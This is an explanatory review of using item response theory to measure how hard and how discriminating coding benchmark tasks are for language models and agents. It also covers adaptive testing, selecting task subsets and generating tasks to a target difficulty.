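|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5, a = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| δ = 0.6, a = 2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The task with δ = 0.6 is much harder for the weakest of these models but easier for the strongest. Ranking tasks by difficulty alone would not show this, so TaskEval also reports discrimination.

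Replacing θ with 1 − θ, δ with 1 − δ and a with −a leaves every expected pass rate in the formula unchanged, so we can't tell from pass rates alone which end of the ability scale is the strong one. Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues handle this by assuming in advance that discriminations are more often positive than negative.

Tambon and colleagues used fitting software from *β⁴-IRT* (2023), a later paper on improving discrimination estimates. They based the starting values for abilities and difficulties on average pass rates, and each task's starting discrimination on the correlation between the models' abilities and their pass rates on that task. The software then adjusted all the values to fit the data.

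The fitted models account for about 93% of the variation in pass rates on both benchmarks, but they have many parameters for the amount of data. On HumanEval+, they use 333 estimated values (two per task and one per language model) to describe 820 pass rates. With only five language models, each task's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from five pass rates.

### Difficulty and discrimination on two benchmarks

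The ranking of models by estimated ability was plausible. GPT-3.5 ranked first, DeepSeek Coder and MagiCoder tied close behind it, and CodeGemma and CodeLlama came next.

Tambon and colleagues plotted every task by difficulty and discrimination. On both benchmarks, the tasks that best separated the models mostly had difficulties between 0.2 and 0.4, though the peak in discrimination was clearer on HumanEval+. Half of the HumanEval+ tasks had difficulties below 0.19, and half of the ClassEval tasks were below 0.15, so at least half of each benchmark fell below this range.

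The range from 0.2 to 0.4 doesn't show which tasks would be useful today, because stronger models would solve nearly all the tasks in it, and only harder tasks would distinguish between those models.

HumanEval+ separated the models better than ClassEval, which had more tasks where a model's expected pass rate was above 90% or below 10%. On over 40% of HumanEval+ tasks, CodeLlama and CodeGemma had less than a 50% chance of writing a correct program, compared with about 25% of tasks for the other three models. Models do much worse on ClassEval than on HumanEval when they have to write whole classes, but single methods are often easy when the prompt supplies the rest of the class.

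Measuring each task separately showed that one benchmark has mostly very easy or very hard tasks, while the other has more in between. Average scores for the two benchmarks would not have shown this difference. People could not easily have identified it either, since developers' ratings of the tasks agreed poorly with the estimates.

### Which kinds of task are hard

To find out what the hard tasks have in common, Tambon and colleagues used software that groups texts by subject. They ran it on the prompts with the least information, kept groups of at least three tasks, and checked and refined the groups' names by hand. This gave 17 topics for HumanEval+ and 21 for ClassEval.

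On HumanEval+, most topics had an average difficulty between 0.3 and 0.5. The harder ones included nested brackets, number sequences such as the Fibonacci numbers, and turning text into numbers, as with Roman numerals. Sequences also had high discrimination, because weaker models such as CodeLlama struggled with them. Turning text into numbers had an average discrimination below 1, so the models did about equally well on those tasks. Someone choosing between models would learn more from the sequence tasks, even though both topics are fairly hard.

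ClassEval had more easy topics, and 48% of its topics had an average difficulty below 0.3. All the models could calculate simple statistics, read files and look things up in a dictionary (a Python structure that stores values under names). They had more trouble encrypting text, replacing parts of a text, and doing calculations such as the correlation between two lists.

SQL requests had an average difficulty of 0.44 and an average discrimination of 0.61. The low discrimination means that the stronger models had little advantage, so all five had a similar weakness. These tasks would be a poor choice for ranking the models, but useful to a developer deciding what further training should cover or a company about to use one of the models on its databases.

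Some topics have too few tasks to support a general conclusion. For example, ClassEval's temperature processing tasks were very hard, but they were few and specialized, all involving room temperature control. The difficulty may have come from those particular classes rather than the topic.

### What models write when a task is hard

A task may be difficult because of its subject or the logic it needs. Tambon and colleagues counted how often the models' programs used constructs such as conditions ("if this is true, do that") and loops, which repeat a step. They divided the counts by the number of lines so that harder tasks would not score higher just because their programs were longer.

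They kept programs that resembled a correct solution closely enough, because counting only correct programs would have left out most attempts at hard tasks. They dropped tasks where fewer than half of the programs met this standard, which left 81% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 86% of the ClassEval tasks. Most of the dropped tasks had difficulties above 0.9, so the results don't cover the very hardest ones.

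The table shows the correlation between a task's difficulty and how often it uses each construct, as a range over the five models. The measure is Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 if the more difficult of two tasks always uses the construct more often, −1 if it always uses it less often, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

| Construct | HumanEval+ | ClassEval |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
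| Arithmetic and logical operations | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.25 |
| Giving values to variables | 0.14 to 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Loops | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

Conditions had the strongest link to difficulty on HumanEval+, but it was only moderate. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.28 means that the harder of two randomly chosen tasks has more conditions per line 64% of the time. The other links were weak, but all four constructs tended to be more common in harder tasks for every model on both benchmarks.

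Tambon and colleagues suggest that models may lose track of the logic when a task needs many conditions and variables. The counts can't confirm this because they come from the programs the models wrote, and a hard task might also have a solution with few conditions. Discrimination had no consistent link to any construct on HumanEval+. On ClassEval, programs for highly discriminating tasks assigned values to variables slightly less often.

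### Negative discrimination and faulty prompts

Task-level estimates can also help find faults in a benchmark. Rodriguez and colleagues used negative discrimination, where weaker models do better than stronger ones, to find bad questions about short texts. Tambon and colleagues later tried it on code.

Negative discrimination reverses the usual meaning of difficulty. The expected pass rate is still 0.5 at θ = δ, but it now falls as ability rises. Here are four invented tasks, with a weaker model at θ = 0.4 and a stronger one at θ = 0.8:

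| Difficulty | Discrimination | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

When discrimination is negative, a difficulty of 0.1 means that both models nearly always fail, and a difficulty of 0.9 means that both usually succeed. Sorting the tasks by difficulty alone would put the third task among the easiest.

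Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues tested the link between negative discrimination and faults by creating faults on purpose. They had 12 programs tell handwritten threes from fives, and flipped the correct answer for 20% of the test images. Most of the images with negative discrimination were ones with flipped answers. When they flipped no answers, no image had negative discrimination.

The method worked only if the programs had learned from data with very few errors. Otherwise, those errors distorted the estimates of ability, and the bad test images no longer stood out. Language models could have a similar problem, because a strong model that has memorized a faulty reference solution might pass a broken task, which would help hide the fault.

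TaskEval's most suspicious tasks are those with negative discrimination and a difficulty below 0.5, which nearly all the models fail. Twelve tasks met these criteria, nine in ClassEval and three in HumanEval+. Tambon and colleagues read all 12 and found faulty prompts in eight, seven of them from ClassEval.

One of the eight requires a function that calculates the cosine of an angle given in degrees. The class already has a helper function called taylor, which approximates the cosine, but the prompt includes only its name and inputs. In the reference solution, the helper converts degrees to radians. Since the prompt doesn't include this detail, most models take the sensible precaution of converting the angle before they call the helper, so the program converts it twice. For an angle of 60 degrees, the result is then about 0.9998 instead of 0.5. CodeLlama and CodeGemma, the two weakest models,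 were right more often than the stronger models because they left out the extra conversion more often.

Tambon and colleagues found no fault in the other four tasks. In one of them, filter_integers, the model must write a function that keeps only the integers in a list. GPT-3.5 often failed this task, while CodeLlama did better. GPT-3.5 usually checked each value with Python's isinstance, which also accepts True and False because Python treats them as a kind of integer. CodeLlama used type, which rejects them, as the tests require. Tambon and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the models' training data, or perhaps from memorization. A stricter reviewer might have blamed the prompt, because it doesn't mention True or False.

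Stronger models can also fail by doing more than the prompt requires. In ClassEval, adding items to a data structure was the only topic with a negative average discrimination. One task is to write a function that adds a course to a classroom's list if it is not already there. The class also has a function for detecting schedule conflicts, and GPT-3.5 added an unrequested check for conflicts, whereas CodeLlama followed the instruction and passed.

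Negative discrimination is a less serious warning sign when a task's difficulty is above 0.5, because most models pass these tasks and the weaker ones may be ahead by chance. Tambon and colleagues note that adding more models might correct or even reverse some of these slopes.

Finding eight faults in 12 tasks is a good result for a few hours of reading, but it doesn't show how many faults the method misses, because the researchers did not check the other 352 tasks in the same way. A fault that makes every model fail would make a task look very hard, but it wouldn't produce negative discrimination. Benchmark builders can use negative discrimination to decide which tasks to check first, but they can't assume that the remaining tasks are sound.

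### Prompts without examples

A serious objection to TaskEval is that removing the examples from a prompt can change the task. An example often specifies details that the description omits, such as the output format. Without it, a model may write a reasonable program that fails the tests.

Tambon and colleagues accept that removing the examples can lower the models' results and make some tasks artificially hard, but they argue that the original examples are too uneven to keep. Some show a simple case and others a tricky one, so a task could seem easy only because its author had picked a helpful example. Removing them all lets the researchers control how much information each prompt contains, which makes the comparison between tasks fairer. They add that this choice affects the values for some tasks but not whether the method works.

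This answer works for examples that only illustrate the description, but not for those that contain part of the requirements. The SQL task with the age range may be such a case, and Tambon and colleagues use it to show how much a missing example can matter. In SQL, a programmer can select ages "between 20 and 30" or ages "at least 20 and at most 30", and both queries find the same records. If the tests compare the text of the query, only one version passes, and without the example the prompt doesn't specify which. The difficulty of 0.75 could then come mostly from this ambiguity. Other SQL tasks may have the same problem, in which case the weakness that all five models seem to have comes at least partly from the prompts.

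TaskEval could deal with this by keeping the examples in half of the prompts. It already varies the amount of information in its prompts. A large gap between a task's results in the two halves would show that the task depends on its examples. This would double the number of programs, unless each prompt got fewer attempts.

### What IRT adds to plain pass rates

A skeptic could doubt that measuring tasks separately requires IRT. Every model in TaskEval attempted every task with the same prompts, so the average pass rate on each task already gives a good idea of how hard it is. The correlation between the models' results on one task and their overall results gives a rough measure of discrimination, and TaskEval itself starts from such a correlation. Average pass rates would also have shown that SQL was hard for all the models. Tambon and colleagues found the two misleading prompts, for the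 SQL task and is_sorted, because they used many wordings, not because they used IRT.

Unlike an average score, IRT can predict how often a model will pass a task it has never attempted, using the model's ability and the task's difficulty and discrimination. An evaluator can then compare models that attempted different tasks, and can leave out tasks whose results the formula already predicts well.

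## The case for selecting tasks by difficulty and discrimination

Supporters of selection would run only the tasks most informative about a model's ability and use the results to estimate its score on the rest.

The potential savings are largest for coding agents. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of a run on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so a developer comparing 20 versions of a scaffold would pay $7,000 to $10,000 for full runs. Some agents cost far more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 per run on a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, with the average cost per task ranging from 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1.

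### What makes a task informative

The usual measure of a task's value is its Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²p(1 − p)

where a is the task's discrimination and p is the model's chance of success. The product p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5 and the result is hardest to predict. It falls to half of that when p is about 0.15 or 0.85, and approaches zero when success or failure is nearly certain.

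Information adds up over tasks, and the total gives the standard error of the ability estimate, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value:

standard error = 1 / √(ΣI)

Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as much information.

Here is the information from two invented tasks, both with a difficulty of 0, about models of different ability:

| Discrimination | θ = 0 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
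|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 1.00 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.037 |

For an average model (θ = 0), the steep task gives as much information as 16 flat ones, and 25 steep tasks give a standard error of 0.2. For a strong model at θ = 2, the same precision would take about 354 steep tasks, because the model passes nearly all of them. At θ = 3 the flat task is more informative than the steep one, though neither gives much information. An evaluator testing a strong model needs harder tasks. For example, a task with a = 2 and a difficulty of 2 would give an information of 1.00 at θ = 2.

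SWE-bench Verified measures the best agents less precisely than it measures median ones. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a two-parameter model to the results of 134 agents on the leaderboard. The benchmark's total information was 278 for a median agent but only 118 for one in the top ten, so the standard error of the ability estimate rose from 0.060 to 0.092. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish between them.

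The tasks that could not separate the top ten agents had a higher average discrimination (2.52) than those that could (1.82). This is because discrimination was estimated from the weak agents of 2023 and the strong ones of 2025 together, and these tasks separated those two groups well. High discrimination is therefore of little use unless a task's difficulty also suits the models being compared.

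### Choosing a fixed subset

The simplest method is to rank tasks by discrimination and keep the highest-ranked ones. An evaluator could do this with Tambon and colleagues' estimates for HumanEval+ and ClassEval, but the selection might include many similar tasks, or tasks at the wrong difficulty.

An early alternative, tinyBenchmarks (2024), reduced several general benchmarks to about 100 questions each. Its developers grouped the questions into clusters and drew each subset from those clusters, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) explains. Every model answers the same short test.

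Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *MetaEval*, also use clusters, but they base them on discrimination, which they define in their own way for multiple-choice questions. They assume that a language model either knows the answer or does not, and that knowing it makes the correct option more plausible by an amount d. If option k has a basic plausibility bₖ and option c is correct, a model that knows the answer chooses it with probability

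exp(b_c + d) / [exp(b_c + d) + Σ exp(bₖ)]

where the sum covers the wrong options. The amount d is the question's discrimination. With four equally plausible options, a model that doesn't know the answer is right 25% of the time. If d = 2, a model that knows it is right 71% of the time. If d = 0, knowing makes no difference and the question can't separate strong models from weak ones.

Wang and colleagues used the results of 213 models on five benchmarks. They estimated the questions' properties from 80% of the models and tested the method on the rest. They grouped questions with similar discrimination, option plausibilities and skill requirements, and kept one question from each group. At the largest subset sizes, the plain score on the subset differed from the full score by 2.7 percentage points on average. Combining it with predictions for the unused questions reduced the error to 2.3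 points. The best result was on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, where 300 of about 12,000 questions (2.5%) gave an average error of 1.2 points. On smaller benchmarks, the subsets were a larger share of the questions. For MuSR, a reasoning test, the largest subset had 125 of the 756 questions (17%).

None of the five benchmarks tests code. The method also doesn't transfer directly to coding tasks, because it depends on which wrong option a model chose, and coding tasks have no list of options.

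For agents, Ndzomga tried keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed, which doesn't require fitting an IRT model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, this cut 89 tasks to 39. The ranking of agents on those 39 tasks had a correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order. On the small SWE-bench subset, using about 20 of the 50 tasks gave a correlation of 0.92 and saved about $94 on a typical run.

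On average, random subsets of the same size did equally well on Terminal-Bench and nearly as well on the SWE-bench subset (a correlation of 0.90). Choosing by pass rate mainly protected against an unlucky draw, since the worst random draw on the SWE-bench subset had a correlation of only 0.70. The rule also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, had only four among its 65.

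Keeping the hardest tasks worked poorly. Across all the benchmarks and tests in the study, the average rank correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.91 for the medium tasks. When nearly every agent fails, the few successes are weak evidence of which agent is better.

A subset that ranks agents well can still give a misleading score. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate agents' scores on four versions of SWE-bench from 10% of the tasks. Their IRT model also used summaries of what earlier agents had done on each task, such as which files they explored and edited. When they chose tasks from SWE-bench Verified only by how informative they were, the estimates were off by 19.3 percentage points on average. This tended to select tasks that were too hard and too similar to each other.

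The team's own method divided the tasks into groups by difficulty, then took the most informative tasks from each group, in numbers proportional to the group's size. The average error fell to 4.3 points. The ranking improved less, with the share of agent pairs in the right order rising from about 88% to 94%.

### Testing adaptively

Even a well-chosen fixed subset has to be a compromise if it is meant for both weak and strong models. An adaptive test chooses tasks separately for each model:

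1. The evaluator estimates every task's difficulty and discrimination from the results of earlier models.
2. The new model starts with a provisional ability, usually 0, the middle of the scale.
3. A program computes how informative each unused task is at the current ability estimate, and gives the model the most informative one.
4. The program updates the ability estimate, using all the results so far.
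5. If the standard error is low enough, or the model has used up its budget of tasks, the test ends. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

Every task in the invented test below has a discrimination of 2. Before the test, the evaluator assumes that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After each task, the evaluator updates the estimate to the most probable ability given this assumption and the results so far. The standard error comes from the formula above.

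| Task | Difficulty | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Pass | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Pass | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Fail | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The next task would have a difficulty of about 0.6. Each of these tasks provides at most 1.00 of information, so the test would need at least 25 of them to reach a standard error of 0.2.

Li and colleagues add two safeguards. Their program picks at random from the five most informative questions, so that the test doesn't rely too heavily on a few questions, and it gives at least 30 questions before stopping. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, models answered an average of 41 questions out of 5,600. The evaluator can also shorten the test by accepting less precision. On WinoGrande, another common-sense test, relaxing the target standard error from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the average length from 70 questions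 to 32, while the average error in ability rose only from 0.155 to 0.179. Their five benchmarks include mathematics and science questions but no code.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues wanted to use adaptive testing to follow models during training, when developers repeat the same tests many times. They tested six language models on six benchmarks, using between 61 and 94 public checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training) of each model. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness, but not code.

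The paper that introduced Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive test, compared it with two methods that use random questions: the share of correct answers and an IRT ability estimate. It used two measures, both of which are better when lower. The first was how far a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark was from its rank on another that tests the same skill, and the second was how much results fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, relative to the overall change during training.

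| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 100 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, share correct | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random questions, IRT ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

With 100 questions, most of the reduction in rank error came from scoring the answers with IRT, and most of the reduction in fluctuation came from choosing the questions adaptively. An evaluator who only wants better rankings could get much of the benefit by scoring a random subset with IRT.

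Adaptive selection also avoided faulty questions. On average, a random set of 100 questions from MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, contained 0.75 questions with a wrong official answer, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. Such questions tend to have low discrimination, so the program rarely picks them.

The number of questions needed for a given precision changed during training. For one model on HellaSwag, it rose from about 20 at the beginning to more than 80 midway, so a fixed-length test would have been too long at some points or too short at others.

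### Adaptive tests of coding agents

Ge and colleagues tried adaptive testing on SWE-bench Verified by replaying recorded results. They held out 30 agents, each combining a language model and a scaffold that also appeared separately in other agents. They could then predict a new agent's ability before it attempted any tasks by adding the estimated abilities of its language model and scaffold.

This initial guess was off by an average of 0.79 on the ability scale. An error of that size could turn a true 50% chance of success into a predicted 69%. Starting from a vague guess and choosing tasks at random took about 10 tasks to reach the same accuracy. A third method started from the vague guess but chose the most informative tasks. After about 40 tasks, all three methods had similar errors.

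The head start of about 10 tasks came from knowing the agent's parts, not from choosing tasks well. The team used the Rasch model, which has no discrimination parameter, so their program selected tasks by difficulty alone.

If 500 tasks cost $350 to $500, 40 tasks would cost about $28 to $40. But 40 random tasks would cost the same and give a similar ability estimate, so the experiment supports using short tests more than it supports selecting tasks carefully.

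Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found a more lasting benefit from selection. This study replayed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with task difficulties estimated from other runs, and also selected by difficulty alone. The table shows the correlation between ability estimates from the short test and from all 500 tasks:

| Tasks | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
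| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Twenty-five adaptively selected tasks did slightly better than 50 random ones. They also predicted an agent's full score with an average error of 3.2 percentage points. With 25 random tasks, the average error was 4.8 points using the same IRT model and 7.0 points using the plain pass rate.

These correlations are high partly because the agents differ so much. The weakest run solved 0.4% of the tasks and the strongest 79.2%, so even a rough test would put most of them in about the right order. An error of 3.2 points is large at the top of the leaderboard, where Liu and colleagues found that the best 30 agents were spread over only 8.8 points. When they compared adjacent agents in this ranking task by task, none of the 29 pairs showed a statistically significant difference, even with all 500 tasks.

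Adaptive testing can't make up for this. In the Rasch model a task's information is at most 0.25, so 25 tasks can't bring the standard error below 0.4, compared with Bulut's median of 0.14 for a full run. A short adaptive test can show that a new agent is roughly as good as the leaders, but an evaluator would need more tasks of the right difficulty to find out which of them is best.

### Matching the tasks to the purpose

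To rank models, an evaluator should choose tasks with high discrimination and a difficulty close to the models' abilities. For other purposes, the evaluator needs tasks that this rule would discard.

A developer looking for weaknesses that all models share needs hard tasks with *low* discrimination, such as the SQL requests in TaskEval. The 51 SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the top ten agents solved are useless for ranking those agents, but may show what agents still can't do. Before any of these agents existed, human reviewers estimated how long each task would take a programmer. They estimated more than an hour for a third of the 51 tasks, but less than 15 minutes for about seven of them (14%). A developer might start by reading those seven to find out whether the agents share a weakness or the tasks are faulty.

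Tracking a model during training requires tasks spread evenly over the difficulty scale, because the model's ability changes greatly. In a simulation by Hofmann and colleagues, the most informative HellaSwag questions were very easy at the start of training and very hard at the end. A subset chosen to rank finished models would show almost no progress early in training, because the model would fail nearly every task. An adaptive test can use harder tasks as the model improves, but only if the benchmark has suitable tasks at every level. Where the benchmark has a gap, the test has to use tasks that are too easy or too hard.

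### Lost topics and circular selection

Critics can object that selecting by discrimination narrows a benchmark to the skills on which models already differ. A subset of HumanEval+ chosen this way would contain many problems about number sequences and few about turning text into numbers, although programmers need both skills.

IRT's estimates of discrimination are also somewhat circular. A one-ability IRT model estimates each language model's ability from all the tasks together, so a task gets a high discrimination when its results agree with the results on the others. If only a few tasks need a certain skill, and the language models that have it are otherwise mediocre, those tasks will appear to discriminate poorly, however well they measure the skill. Removing them makes the remaining tasks agree with each other even more, so the selection looks better than it is.

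To keep topics from being lost, Li and colleagues recommend setting quotas, which they call content balancing. The evaluator decides in advance what share of the test each topic should have. At each step, the program can take the most informative task from the topic that is furthest below its share.

Quotas make the test less efficient. Suppose one topic's tasks have an information of 0.8 each and another's only 0.2. Twenty tasks from the first topic give a standard error of 0.25, while ten from each give 0.32. With equal quotas, reaching 0.25 takes 32 tasks. That is still far fewer than 500, and the 12 extra tasks seem worthwhile for a test that covers both topics.

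For repository tasks, the evaluator could set quotas by software project. Bulut found that the project explained only 7% of the variation in difficulty on SWE-bench Verified, so the larger projects probably include both easy and hard tasks. But projects are an imperfect substitute for topics, since one codebase can involve many kinds of work.

Quotas are not enough when a benchmark covers largely unrelated skills. Ramprasath's Stanford student project, *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, compared five ways of shortening six benchmarks, none of them about code. With 20% of the questions, the best method reproduced the ranking on MMLU with a correlation of 0.99. On BBQ, which tests for several kinds of social bias, the best correlation was 0.65. For such benchmarks, reporting a separate result for each skill, with enough tasks for each, makes more sense than looking for a better subset.

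An evaluator can counter the circularity by reserving part of every test for randomly chosen tasks. Ndzomga also recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and selecting tasks again if the correlation between the short and full rankings falls below 0.75. Full runs are expensive, but without results on the discarded tasks, nobody would notice if a task that all the old models failed had begun to distinguish between new ones.

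## The case for generating tasks to a target difficulty

Selection can only use tasks that already exist. In the Rasch model, a task whose difficulty equals a model's ability has an information of 0.25, but a task three units too easy has only 0.045. If a benchmark has nothing harder, an evaluator needs more than five of these easy tasks to replace one well-matched task. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows in a simulation how the size of the task bank matters. Adaptive tests that drew on 5,236 safety questions reached a reliability of 95% after 31 questions, but 31 were not enough with a much smaller bank.

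Selection can't fix leaks either, because a short test made of leaked tasks is still leaked. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) describes how benchmark builders deal with both problems in that field, where models turn pictures of web pages into code. For the strongest benchmarks, builders turn each real page into a fictional one with the same structure, so that no model has seen it. Some builders also control difficulty directly, for example by limiting the size of the codebase or planting defects in a working program.

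New tasks would fix the leak, but an evaluator can compare a model tested on them with a model tested on the originals only if the new tasks' difficulties are known on the old scale. This is the main argument for generating tasks to a target difficulty, and existing methods differ in how closely they follow it.

### Generating first and measuring later

EvoEval is an early example of generation without difficulty estimates. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, had a language model rewrite existing benchmark tasks in several ways, such as by adding constraints. The 51 models they tested scored 39.4% lower on average than on benchmarks like HumanEval, with drops ranging from 19.6% to 47.7%. The rankings also changed drastically.

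Xia and colleagues take these results as a sign that models had overfitted to the old benchmarks. The drop in average scores can't show this by itself, because harder tasks would also lower scores. The changed rankings are better evidence, since in the Rasch model harder tasks wouldn't change the expected order of the language models. The rankings may have changed because some models had memorized more of the old tasks than others, or because the new tasks need different skills or contain faults.

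AutoCodeBench, from the Chinese company Tencent, uses difficulty only as a filter. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, built its tasks in the reverse of the usual order:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, turns a piece of real code from GitHub into a self-contained solution, and writes inputs to test it with.
2. A computer runs the solution on these inputs and records the outputs, which become the expected answers in the tests.
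3. DeepSeek-V3 writes the problem description last, from the solution and the tests.
4. A weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempts each problem ten times, and the pipeline drops any problem that it solves every time.
5. A third model, DeepSeek-R1, looks for mismatches between the description and the tests, such as requirements that the description doesn't mention.
6. The pipeline samples from the remaining problems so that no category dominates.

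Because the expected answers come from running the solution, the language model never has to work them out, and the tests always agree with the solution. The weak point is the description, which can leave out something the tests need. Chou and colleagues found that models often left out the name of the function that the tests would call.

The team used this process for six programming languages and produced tasks in 14 others mainly by translation. This yielded 3,920 problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. Claude Opus 4, the best of the models tested, solved 52.4% of the problems, and all the models together solved 74.8%. Six professional annotators checked problems in six of the languages and judged 87.6% of those problems valid.

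On a sample of 3,600 problems, the difficulty filter in step 4 cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 51.4% to 31.6%. The check in step 5 then raised it to 38.7%, and the scores of the other four models in the comparison also rose. Removing problems can raise a score this much only if the model had failed many of them. The weakest model's score rose from 17.1% to 22.0%, which implies that DeepSeek-R1 rejected at least a fifth of the problems that had passed the difficulty filter. A filter that selects problems a model fails will also keep some that nobody could reasonably solve, so any search for hard tasks needs a separate check for faulty ones.

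Using one model as the filter also made the difficulty uneven across languages. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the problems in Elixir, a less common language, but only 40.3% in Python. Chou and colleagues suggest that the filter kept simple problems in the less common languages because DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite was too weak in those languages to solve them. The filter model also failed 2,428 of the 3,920 problems on all ten attempts, so its results can't distinguish problems slightly beyond its ability from those far beyond it.

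### Learning to write bugs

For repository tasks, a generator can start from a working project and break it. The project already has tests and a working installation, which are the parts of a task that take the most work to create. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to introduce bugs this way. Its training data was 13,407 real bug fixes from 688 projects, reversed so that the fixed code was the input and the original buggy code was the output.

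The trained model reads a file of correct code and proposes a change that introduces a bug. The pipeline applies the change, runs the project's tests, and keeps the bug only if at least one previously passing test fails. Another language model then writes a GitHub-style issue describing the problem. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes the bug in words, and another model makes the change without being told that it is a bug.

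The team ran four models on the results and on two benchmarks of human-written tasks. These are the percentages they solved:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE | SWE-at-Scale | SWE-at-Scale+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92 | 54 | 48 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70 | 24 | 32 | 17 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94 | 63 | 42 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 97 | 59 | 44 | 37 |

The generated bugs come from the same files as the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and are much harder, but they don't separate these models any better. The gap between the best and worst scores is 27 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, 39 on DeepSWE, and only 20 on SWE-at-Scale+. Lower scores leave more room for improvement, but they don't mean that the tasks discriminate well.

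Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty only after generating the tasks and didn't aim for a particular level. Their method's strength is that it can produce many distinct tasks. After 200 attempts on each file, 88% of the usable bugs were still different from each other. A builder could calibrate a large collection of such tasks and pick the ones that fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty.

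### Adding constraints to hard tasks

HardEval, the 2024 version of TaskEval, used its difficulty estimates to decide what to generate. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Programming Task Difficulty for Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did not yet use IRT. They scored each program by combining whether it passed all the tests with how closely it resembled the nearest correct program. They then averaged these scores for each of the three levels of information in the prompts and computed

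difficulty = 1 − (0.625 L₁ + 0.225 L₂ + 0.15 L₃)

where L₁ is the average for prompts with the least information and L₃ the average for those with the most. If the averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the difficulty is 0.63. Equal weights would give 0.57. The team counted a task as hard if its difficulty was above 0.5, which is about what a task would get if every program failed but was nearly identical to a correct one. By this measure, 21% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 27% of the ClassEval tasks were hard.

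These shares depend on the weights, and Tambon and colleagues had no independent measure of difficulty for setting those weights. They assumed that a benchmark should not look overwhelmingly easy or hard, so they chose weights that made the distribution of difficulties fairly compact and symmetrical. Whether a task is labelled "hard" therefore depends partly on this choice.

To generate new tasks, the team first showed GPT-4 easy and hard tasks from the same topic and asked for more hard ones. This didn't work, because each topic had too few tasks to show what made the hard ones hard. They then gave GPT-4 more specific instructions, either to add a constraint to a hard task or to move a constraint from a hard task to an easy one.

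One of the new tasks asks for a function that swaps capital and small letters, then replaces each vowel with the letter two places later in the alphabet, so "Ab1" becomes "cB1". If the text contains no letters, the function reverses the text instead. None of these steps is difficult, but a model has to implement all of them in the right order.

From each benchmark, the team chose three topics in which at least a third of the tasks were hard. They checked GPT-4's suggestions by hand until they had five valid tasks per topic, and wrote the reference solutions and tests themselves. Then they measured the new tasks as they had the old ones, with 18 prompts per task and the same five models.

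| Benchmark | Topic | Lowest difficulty | Highest difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Patterns | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| HumanEval+ | Encoding | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| HumanEval+ | Sequences | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ClassEval | Structure calculations | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| ClassEval | SQL requests | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ClassEval | Data formats | 0.31 | 0.88 |

Of the 30 new tasks, 28 scored above 0.5. The exceptions were a patterns task at 0.46 and a data formats task at 0.31. The borrowed constraint didn't quite fit the data formats task, so the team had relaxed it. More generally, they suggest that such failures may occur because the constraint GPT-4 moves isn't the one that made the original task hard.

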